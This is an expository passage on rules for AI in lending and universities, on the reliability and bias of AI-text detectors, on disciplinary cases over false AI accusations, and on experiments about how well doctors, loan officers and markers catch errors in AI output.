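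The Duty requires a British lender to check more than the accuracy of its chatbot's messages. Suppose the chatbot answers questions about missed payments correctly, but in 400 words that many customers misread, and they then incur further charges. The lender should test whether customers understand the answer and whether those who use the chatbot fare worse than those who phone. It also has to consider customers in vulnerable circumstances, who may need to speak to a person. The weakness of such a broad standard is that a lender cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy the FCA, whereas the American rules for brokers set a numerical threshold of 25 retail investors.

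Britain requires lenders to explain less about a refusal than the United States does. If information from a credit reference agency led to the refusal, the lender must tell the applicant and identify the agency, but no British rule like Regulation B requires it to give its principal reasons. Data protection law does let people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The European Union goes further for consumer loans. Under a directive that has applied since 20 November 2026, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation and a review.

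British discrimination law is now stricter than the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, so a lender whose model disadvantages an ethnic group has to show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A British applicant in Tom Price's position cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but he can complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the lender if he accepts it.

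## How universities decide what AI use to allow in student work

Legislators have generally left coursework and marking to universities, so a university that accuses a student of cheating with AI is bound mainly by its own rules, whereas a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its specific reasons. Each university has to decide which uses of AI count as cheating and how much evidence justifies a punishment.

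### From the misconduct code to the appeal

An academic senate or similar body approves the university's misconduct code. Most codes forbid plagiarism and unauthorised assistance, and many now add that using generative AI without permission is misconduct. The lecturer usually decides what to permit, through a course policy and instructions for each assignment. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, has no college-wide AI policy, and its departments and teachers set their own.

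Suppose Ana Costa, a history student whose first language is Portuguese, writes an essay and asks a chatbot to tidy the English. Her university's code forbids unauthorised AI, her course policy allows AI "to support learning", and the assignment sheet doesn't mention AI. Her lecturer in another course explicitly allows AI editing. Ana could reasonably conclude that tidying is allowed in her history essay, and her history lecturer could reasonably disagree.

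A lecturer might suspect AI use because of an invented reference, a sudden change of style or a high score from an AI-text detector, which is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. Unaided markers are poor at spotting AI-written work. In 2024 Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading reported submitting AI-written answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers who did not know about the test missed 94 per cent of the AI-written answers, which received higher grades on average than those of real students.

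A lecturer who suspects misconduct normally reports it to an academic integrity officer. The university informs the student of the allegation, and she can reply in writing or at a hearing, often with an adviser. The officer or a panel then decides whether misconduct is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Penalties for a first offence are often light, such as a workshop or a lost mark, but a second offence can lead to suspension or expulsion.

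An appeal panel usually considers only whether the first panel followed the procedure, whether there is new evidence and whether the penalty was proportionate. After that, students in England and Wales can complain free of charge to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, and Australian students have had a National Student Ombudsman since February 2025. American students may have to sue. The Constitution requires public universities to give students notice and a fair chance to respond before a serious punishment, while judges hold private universities mainly to their own published rules.

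### What quality agencies ask for

Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has asked for more than its counterparts. In June 2024 it told every higher education provider to submit a credible plan for addressing the risk AI poses to its qualifications, and every provider replied, according to TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies for Australian higher education*. Providers had a strong reason to reply, because they need TEQSA's registration to operate. National standards also require them to ensure that students have demonstrated what the course says they will learn.

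In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), TEQSA and its expert panel call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" at present and advise universities to redesign assessment instead of investing mainly in detection. A university can permit AI within limits, set tasks where AI makes no difference to what students have to show, or supervise the work. TEQSA's *New resource for gen AI and assurances of learning* describes a further guide, published in June 2026, on abilities such as critical thinking and evaluative judgement.

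TEQSA said it would move from advice towards regulation in 2026. The Australian government introduced a bill in late November that would widen the agency's powers and raise fines (Norton, 2026, *TEQSA reform legislation*). A Senate inquiry is taking submissions until 15 January.

In the United Kingdom, the Quality Assurance Agency, a charity that advises universities on standards, has recommended that they set fewer assessments, each testing more of a course, and be cautious about AI detectors. Its advice on AI is not binding, but the Office for Students, England's regulator, sets binding conditions that require assessment to be effective and qualifications to be credible. A university that awarded degrees for work a chatbot could do unaided might break these conditions, but the regulator would have to show that this had happened.

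UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, has no power over universities, but in 2023 it published guidance urging governments to regulate generative AI in education and institutions to vet tools before adopting them. Nearly two-thirds of the universities that responded to a UNESCO survey published in 2025 had guidance on AI or were writing it.

US law bars the Department of Education from directing what universities teach. In July 2025 the department told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI, for example for tutoring, if they followed existing law and kept educators in charge. It did not tell universities how to deal with cheating. An older federal rule requires accreditors to check that universities have a way to establish that the student who enrols in an online course is the one who completes it. A secure password can satisfy this rule, but it doesn't show whether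 the student, another person or an AI tool wrote an essay.

### How much students use AI, and how they respond to rules

The share of undergraduates in Britain using generative AI for assessments rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025, according to *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025). *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that it had reached 94 per cent among 1,054 full-time undergraduates polled in December 2025. Kortext, which sells digital study tools, sponsors the surveys.

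Students use AI more often to understand material than to write for them. Of the students polled, 61 per cent had asked AI to explain concepts and 49 per cent to summarise an article. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it, and 12 per cent had put AI text directly into assessed work, up from 3 per cent two years earlier. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, has similar figures. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that 53.6 per cent of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI writing, and that in 10 per cent AI had written more than four-fifths of the text. These figures come from Turnitin's own detector, so they include its errors.

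British students are split on whether their institution encourages them to use AI, with about 37 per cent agreeing that it does and 36 per cent disagreeing. Two-thirds said that assessment had changed a lot in response to AI. Forty-two per cent said that fear of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53 per cent a year earlier. Some students who avoid AI also fear being accused, and one student described a "constant worry that my work will flag AI detection".

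In the Middlebury study, Contractor and Reyes looked more closely at how rules affect behaviour. They emailed a survey to all 2,760 students between December 2024 and February 2025 and offered a gift card lottery. Of these students, 739 (26.8 per cent) started the survey and 634 completed enough of it to be included. After weighting the answers to match the college's mix of majors, the researchers found that 82.7 per cent had used generative AI during the semester.

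They then asked students how likely they would be to use AI under four policies.

| Policy | Likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Free use | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

Banning AI greatly changed what students said they would do, but requiring them to cite it had about the same effect as having no rule. This may be partly because only 31.4 per cent of students knew how to cite AI. Nineteen per cent found their courses' AI rules unclear.

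The study covers only Middlebury, a small, selective college, and heavy users may have been more or less willing to answer than others, although a student newspaper survey with a higher response rate found a similar level of use. Students also rated all four policies in a single question, which may have led them to exaggerate the differences. A Norwegian study by Carvajal and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each student one randomly chosen policy. In that study, a ban lowered intended use by 20.7 percentage points among men and 37.2 among women, so an unenforced ban might mainly restrain women. Both studies measured intentions, and students who say they would obey a ban may not do so when a deadline is near.

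Students with jobs may face their employer's AI rules as well as their university's. For *Generative AI Usage of University Students*, Walke and Föller (2025) interviewed eleven part-time students in Germany, one of whom worked at a bank that blocked all generative AI tools to protect customer data.

### What AI-text detectors measure

A lecturer can check a plagiarism match against the source, but an AI-text detector provides no source to compare. Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word from the ones before it. "The cat sat on the mat" has low perplexity, and "the cat sat on the subpoena" has higher perplexity. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually scores low. Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart.

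An AI detector gives each text a score, and its developer or user chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more AI writing but also more work by honest writers. A percentage means different things in different products. Turnitin's figure is the share of the text that it attributes to AI, so a score of 84 per cent does not mean an 84 per cent chance that the student cheated.

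The best commercial detectors rarely flag text that no AI has touched. In *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the University of Melbourne tells staff that Turnitin had a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent in a test on 800,000 papers submitted before 2019. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a test in which two other products, Pangram and GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. With only 200 human texts, however, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

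The way universities read the results can easily reduce this accuracy. Some detectors label a text "mixed" when they attribute part of it to AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate on old university admissions essays rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels as AI and accepted less confident results.

Editing is the larger difficulty. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 642 published abstracts in three ways. The results for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate chatbots, show what the detectors respond to.

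| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| AI improved the prose | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI improved the prose after reading the article | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

Both detectors are good at identifying text that a model has written or edited, but they can't determine whose ideas it expresses. If Ana Costa's chatbot did much more than correct her grammar, a detector might well flag her essay, even though she did the research and built the argument. The researchers asked for rewritten prose, not just corrections, so lighter proofreading may trigger fewer flags. They also tested abstracts by published scholars rather than student essays.

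Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of original chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 26.6 per cent of those in theology. Karr and colleagues link higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so some of the recent authors probably used AI. Neither explanation helps a lecturer judge a single essay. Detectors also miss most AI text that has been run through software built to disguise it, so they are most likely to catch students who did not try to hide their AI use.

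### The dispute over non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) reproduces the result. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The researchers attributed the errors to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, because people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When ChatGPT enriched the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

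Turnitin replied that its own detector treated non-native writers significantly worse only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). That paper also raises the concern that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. The perplexity explanation may not hold in every language, since *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably on average than native speakers.

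*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared manuscripts by non-native English-speaking academics before and after professional human editing. On texts written before ChatGPT, 13 publicly available detectors had false-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Editing changed these rates in no consistent direction, raising Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent and lowering MAGE's from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent. The study included no native writers for comparison and none of the main commercial detectors, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

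There is good evidence that some detectors are biased on short English texts, but it is still unclear whether the commercial products that universities use are biased on full-length essays. A university could test this by running essays that its international and domestic students submitted before November 2022 through the detector it plans to buy. An American university would first have to check that FERPA allows it to share those essays with the supplier.

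### A thousand essays

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays and AI has written 100 of them, matching the 10 per cent that Turnitin reported in Australia. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI-written essays flags 80. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 9 of the 900 honest essays, so 90 per cent of the 89 flagged essays are AI-written. If the rate is 4 per cent, it flags 36 honest essays, and only 69 per cent of the 116 flagged essays are AI-written.

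The same detector's flags are less reliable where cheating is rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 16 of them and, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, about 10 honest ones. More than a third of the flags would be wrong.

Allowing AI editing makes this much worse. Suppose 300 of the 900 honest students use AI to edit their essays, and the detector flags 38 per cent of those essays, as GPTZero did with edited abstracts. That would be 114 essays. With 6 false positives among the other 600 honest students, the university would have 200 flagged essays, of which only 80 broke the rules. A flagged student would then be more likely to be innocent than guilty.

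An honest student also faces this risk with each essay she submits. If she submits 40 during her degree and the detector has a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag is about one in three, assuming the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a style that triggers a detector once will tend to trigger it again. False flags would then fall mostly on a few students, and a panel could easily mistake several flags for a pattern of cheating.

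The 90 per cent figure describes a group of essays and takes no account of the evidence an individual student can provide, though panels that decide on the balance of probabilities may think it is more than enough. Drafts, a file's version history and a conversation with the student about the essay's argument can all make the probability much higher or lower for that student.

### Accusations that failed

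The judgment in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) describes the case of Orion Newby, an autistic student who enrolled at Adelphi University in New York in 2024, in a programme that provides tutoring and other support. That November he submitted a history essay that he had written with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100 per cent, and his professor gave it a mark of zero. Newby denied using AI to write it but, by the professor's account, said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. He submitted results from two other detectors that his parents had run, both of which put the chance of AI writing at zero.

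In December the university's integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the office to reach its own decision, and that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that Newby had not had an adviser of his choice, that the university had ignored the other detectors' results, and that an appeal to the same officer was not meaningful. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found he had not used AI, but Marber did not decide whether he had used it or whether Turnitin's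 score was accurate. The penalty was a workshop, but his parents had hired a lawyer, which few students can afford, because a second offence could have meant expulsion.

A careful disciplinary procedure can protect a university in court even if it didn't use an AI detector. The law firm Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with that of Haishan Yang, whom the University of Minnesota expelled from a doctoral programme for allegedly using AI in an exam. Yang's examiners relied on a change in his writing style and on ideas the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, had an advocate, presented evidence and could appeal.

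Citing internal documents, Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It also said it had immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone, although emails and documents that the Australian broadcaster ABC obtained indicated that it regularly relied on the detector's report.

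Dismissing a case did not undo the harm to the student. One nursing student's transcript read "results withheld" for six months, and she believes this is part of why she missed out on a graduate job. Officers asked some students for their notes and internet search histories. The university says it has ended this practice. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

### Bans, declarations and scales

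Lecturers can write a ban in one sentence, and the Middlebury answers suggest that many students would obey it. A ban is also fair to students who need to practise writing unaided. But in unsupervised work it mostly restrains honest students. Some Middlebury students objected that obeying a ban puts them at a disadvantage against classmates who use AI secretly. Enforcement then relies on detectors, which make the errors described above.

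Under declared use, a student may use AI if she says how. This suits disciplines where the method matters, and an honest declaration protects someone like Ana Costa if a detector flags her essay. But a student who fears a lower mark has no incentive to declare. In a 2024 study at King's Business School in London, Gonsalves reported that up to 74 per cent of students had failed to make a compulsory declaration. Lecturers could encourage declarations by promising not to mark down AI use that the rules allow, and by showing students what a good declaration looks like.

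Scales of permitted use set how much AI students may use in each assignment. The best known, the AI Assessment Scale by Perkins, Furze, Roe and MacVaugh, has five levels, from no AI to extensive use. Ana's lecturer could have chosen a level that allowed AI for planning but not for editing, and Ana would have known what was allowed. After a pilot at British University Vietnam, Furze and colleagues reported fewer AI misconduct cases and a 5.9 per cent rise in attainment. However, the pilot had no comparison group, and misconduct cases fall automatically when a university permits what it used to punish. Marks may also rise because AI improves the work.

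The main objection to scales is that nobody can tell which level a student stayed within. TEQSA argues that in most instances, allowing any AI use effectively allows it for the whole task. Corbin, Dawson and Liu made the same case in 2025, arguing that only changes to the assessment itself, rather than to what teachers tell students, can secure a mark. A scale still helps students who want to follow the rules, but it doesn't show employers what a graduate can do alone.

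### Supervised exams and the two-lane system

In a supervised exam, the university knows who is working and what they can consult. Work done with AI can give a misleading picture of what students can do without it. In an experiment in Turkish high schools, Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice sessions. Their practice scores rose by 48 per cent, but when they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had it.

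Timed exams reward speed and memory, can disadvantage disabled students and cannot assess a two-month research project. TEQSA warns that universities may return to them because they are familiar, and so worsen existing inequities. Oral exams test understanding better but take more staff time. Examining 200 students for 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, not counting a second examiner or record-keeping.

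The University of Sydney divides assessment into two "lanes". Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, and students may not use AI in them unless the teacher allows it. In open assessments, such as essays and projects done at home, students may use AI and teachers guide them in using it well. Danny Liu, one of the system's designers, told Bergin that the aim is to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating". The University of New England's *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA* describes a similar scheme for 2026, under which lecturers cannot prohibit or restrict AI in the open lane.

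The approach removes most of the need for detectors, because using AI in an open task is no longer an offence, but it can let students pass a course on work that AI largely did. Suppose an open essay counts for 60 per cent of a course and a supervised exam for 40. A student who gets 80 for an essay that AI largely wrote and 20 in the exam finishes with 56, a comfortable pass if the pass mark is 50. The university can prevent this by also requiring students to pass the exam, but then the exam decides who passes, and students may reasonably ask why they should put much effort into the essay.

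A university also has to decide how many secure tasks a degree needs. TEQSA describes three routes. Securing one task in every course is quick to introduce and leaves lecturers in control, but a degree of 24 courses needs at least 24 secure tasks, and each lecturer has to know how to run one. The second route, planning security across the whole degree, might need only eight tasks, which could each be longer and better. It works well in medicine or engineering, where students follow a common path, but badly where students choose freely among departments. The third route combines the two, for example by securing a major as a whole and other courses one by one. It suits complicated degrees but gives students different rules in different parts of the degree.

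There is not yet much evidence on whether two-lane systems improve learning. A related experiment at Middlebury suggests that the effect of open tasks depends on how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes report that access to AI raised test scores, but a week later the gain remained for students who had worked with the AI and had faded for those who had it do the work. An open lane without teaching on how to use AI would leave lasting gains to chance. Students who can pay for stronger models also have an advantage in open tasks, unless the university provides a tool for everyone.

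Outside bodies may start selling assurance that students earned their degrees themselves. Times Higher Education's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026) reports on a proposed standard that a former Australian chief scientist says would guarantee human performance. Such a mark could be no more reliable than the secure assessments it is based on.

Distance learning is the hardest case. A university whose students live hundreds of miles away has to pay for local exam centres, hold live oral exams by video or watch students through their webcams. Oral exams by video are vulnerable to deepfakes, which TEQSA lists as a development universities need to monitor. Webcam software that uses AI to look for cheating will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

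## Does checking by a person catch AI errors?

Hospitals, banks and universities mostly plan to catch AI mistakes by having a person check the output. A doctor signs the AI scribe's note, a loan officer edits the credit memo and a lecturer approves the suggested mark. Regulators rely on this check too. The FDA excludes some decision-support software from its device rules only if a clinician can review the basis of each recommendation, the OCC includes human oversight in its framework, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses. None of them sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

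*Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes two ways automation bias can make a person's check fail. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because a chatbot suggested it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag, as when a doctor signs a note without noticing that a patient's penicillin allergy is missing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held to account, so a result from one setting is only a rough guide to another.

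### Doctors who received wrong advice

The clearest experiment with a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and is described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for a randomly chosen half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six cases for the rest. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

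Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent and those with flawed advice 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points.

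The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The AI's error rate was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, which may have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is nearly always right.

Wrong advice from older kinds of AI has similar effects. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

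In practice, doctors do not simply accept whatever a language model writes. The trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable sign of copying. In pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. These results do not show how many errors remained after editing.

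### Loan officers and markers

*Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?* (Jung, 2025), the largest experiment on lending, found that people can follow bad advice and reject good advice in the same session. Jung asked 720 loan officers in Egypt to judge past small-business loans whose outcomes were known, and paid them for accuracy. In the round with AI, some officers worked alone. Others received recommendations and reasons from a chatbot, and some of these could also ask it questions. Jung fixed the recommendations in advance so that eight out of ten were right. Both wrong ones were to approve loans that later defaulted.

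Loan officers without the chatbot were right about 55 per cent of the time. Those who could only read its recommendations were right 64.2 per cent of the time, and those who could also question it were right 61.9 per cent of the time, despite spending 45 per cent longer on each loan. Following every recommendation would have been right 80 per cent of the time, and approving every loan 60 per cent, because six in ten had been repaid. Being able to question the chatbot also increased prejudice. When it wrongly recommended approval, officers who could question it accepted the advice for men's names 11.3 percentage points more often than officers who could only read it. The decisions affected no real borrowers, and GPT-4o's own predictions for these loans were right only 48 per cent of the time, so the experiment shows how officers respond to mostly accurate advice, not how accurate GPT-4o's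 advice was in 2025.

Telling staff about a fault in an AI system may not make them correct for it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some had help from a predictive model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had. Participants followed both models equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

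A field experiment with a conventional scoring algorithm was more encouraging. Tian Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that human reviewers improved lending decisions in a small set of cases, mainly where the algorithm's stated reasons did not fit together. Showing reviewers those reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but they were right more often when they did, and the lender turned away fewer good borrowers. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse. There is still little good evidence on banks' use of language models, but *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a planned trial that would give some of a bank's loan officers a general AI model trained on the bank's past loans.

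Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which novice and expert graders scored English learners' essays with a language model's help. The model made graders faster and more accurate, particularly on essays where its confidence was low. The researchers did not plant wrong marks, so the study does not show how often a tired lecturer would approve a 58 that should have been a 68. A university could measure this cheaply by asking lecturers to mark old essays with suggested marks, some of them deliberately wrong.

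### What a reviewer needs

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system that was not a language model. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), they abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice from the system. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Haste probably does more harm when people check text than when they check a single number, because a reviewer can skip half a page without noticing.

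The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the AI tool. Ruth Hall's doctor heard her mention penicillin, so he might notice that the note leaves it out, but a colleague who sees only the note could not. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with data from a company whose loan officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they had gathered more "soft" information that does not appear in accounts, such as an impression of how the owner runs the shop. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's.

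Experienced staff catch more AI errors than inexperienced staff, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. A hospital that gives checking to its most junior staff because it looks like clerical work is therefore choosing the people most likely to miss errors.

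Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the AI's recommendation. In follow-up interviews and workshops, Gaudeul's participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Formal authority can also have little effect if the employer makes it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it, for example by requiring a loan officer to write a justification only when she rejects one.

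### Ten thousand notes

Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes and 2 per cent of them, or 200, contain a serious error. Doctors spend two minutes checking each note, or 333 hours in total. If they catch 70 per cent of the errors, they find 140 and leave 60 in the records, spending 2.4 hours per error found. If they catch 40 per cent, they find 80 and leave 120, spending 4.2 hours per error found. The hospital has 10,000 signatures either way, so it cannot tell from its records which case it is in.

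Actual catch rates are hard to find. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider health care, cites a study by Zhou and colleagues (2018) in which checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a fall of almost 90 per cent. That figure is too optimistic for a modern scribe because professional transcriptionists corrected the drafts before the doctors signed them. Speech recognition also tends to leave a visibly wrong word on the page, whereas a fluent summary that omits an allergy looks complete. The review adds that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, which would come to 750 hours for 10,000 notes.

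Checking finds fewer errors per hour when the scribe is better. If only 0.2 per cent of notes contained a serious error, the same 333 hours would find 14 of the 20 errors, which is 24 hours of checking for each one found. A doctor would meet an error about once in 500 notes, and few people stay alert through that many. Even if the doctors' catch rate fell to 40 per cent, 12 errors would remain, so patients would still be safer than with the worse scribe, even with attentive doctors checking its notes.

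Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed one in 200 of the correct notes, they would add 49 errors, nearly as many as the better reviewers missed. This risk matters more as AI improves. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

The table below compares ways of checking the original 10,000 notes. It assumes that two readers make independent mistakes, and that an automatic check flags 1,000 notes, including 60 per cent of the notes with errors that the first reader missed. A second reader then spends five minutes on each flagged note.

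| Arrangement | Reading time | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 200 |
| One reader who catches 40% | 333 hours | 120 |
| One reader who catches 70% | 333 hours | 60 |
| Two readers who each catch 70% | 667 hours | 18 |
| One reader who catches 70%, then a second reader for flagged notes | 417 hours | About 35 |
| One reader who catches 70%, for a random sample of 500 notes | 17 hours | About 193 |

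### Better ways to check

Showing reviewers the AI's sources is the most popular remedy, with mixed results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

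Physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support for the wrong answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The citations were still informative, since the model was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where most physicians saw support and on 65.8 per cent of the others.

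*Trusting the Tool* summarises research finding that explanations help most when checking an answer is much easier than working it out, and that otherwise they can make people rely on AI too much. The format of the explanation also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when given a list of possible diagnoses. The result for lists is a problem for the FDA, which treats a list as more respectful of a clinician's judgement than a single answer. For an AI scribe, the easiest source to check is the transcript. Linking each sentence of the note to the matching line would expose an invented symptom within seconds, but it would not reveal a missing allergy, because the note would have no sentence about it to link.

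Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer should reduce its influence on them, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It does not always improve results. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 per cent and the others 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the researchers had not planted errors in the AI's opinions, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the physicians who saw its opinion first were mostly seeing good advice.

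In the same trial, physicians who answered before consulting the chatbot pasted their answer into it along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the chatbot's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. A second opinion that copies the first is worthless as a check, so reviewers should keep their own answers out of the prompt. Answering first suits a lecturer, who can write down a mark before seeing the AI's. It works less well for a doctor using an AI scribe, because writing the full note first would make the scribe unnecessary, but the doctor could jot down any allergies and new medicines before opening the draft.

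Second reading is the check with the longest record outside AI. Universities already use second markers, and this works best when the second marker cannot see the first mark. In the calculation, the second reader spends 333 hours finding 42 more errors, which leaves 18. This is the best case, because two doctors who both overlook omissions would leave far more, and a second doctor who sees the first one's signature may read less carefully.

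Sampling corrects few errors, but it lets the institution measure how well its tool and its reviewers perform. If a careful reading of 500 notes found 10 serious errors, the true rate would probably be between about 1 and 3.6 per cent. That is precise enough to detect a bad update from the supplier, but not a small decline in accuracy. If the hospital samples notes that doctors have already signed, it can estimate how many errors they miss. It can measure their catch rate more directly by slipping test notes with known errors into their queues, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. The test notes must never reach a real patient's record.

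Automatic checks have the most direct experimental support, from one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

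The trial does not show which of the two cues helped. Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to spot than the mistakes that models share. An ordinary program avoids this problem when it has something reliable to check against. It can compare a draft note with the patient's allergy list, or check that the deposits and withdrawals in Tom Price's bank statements add up.

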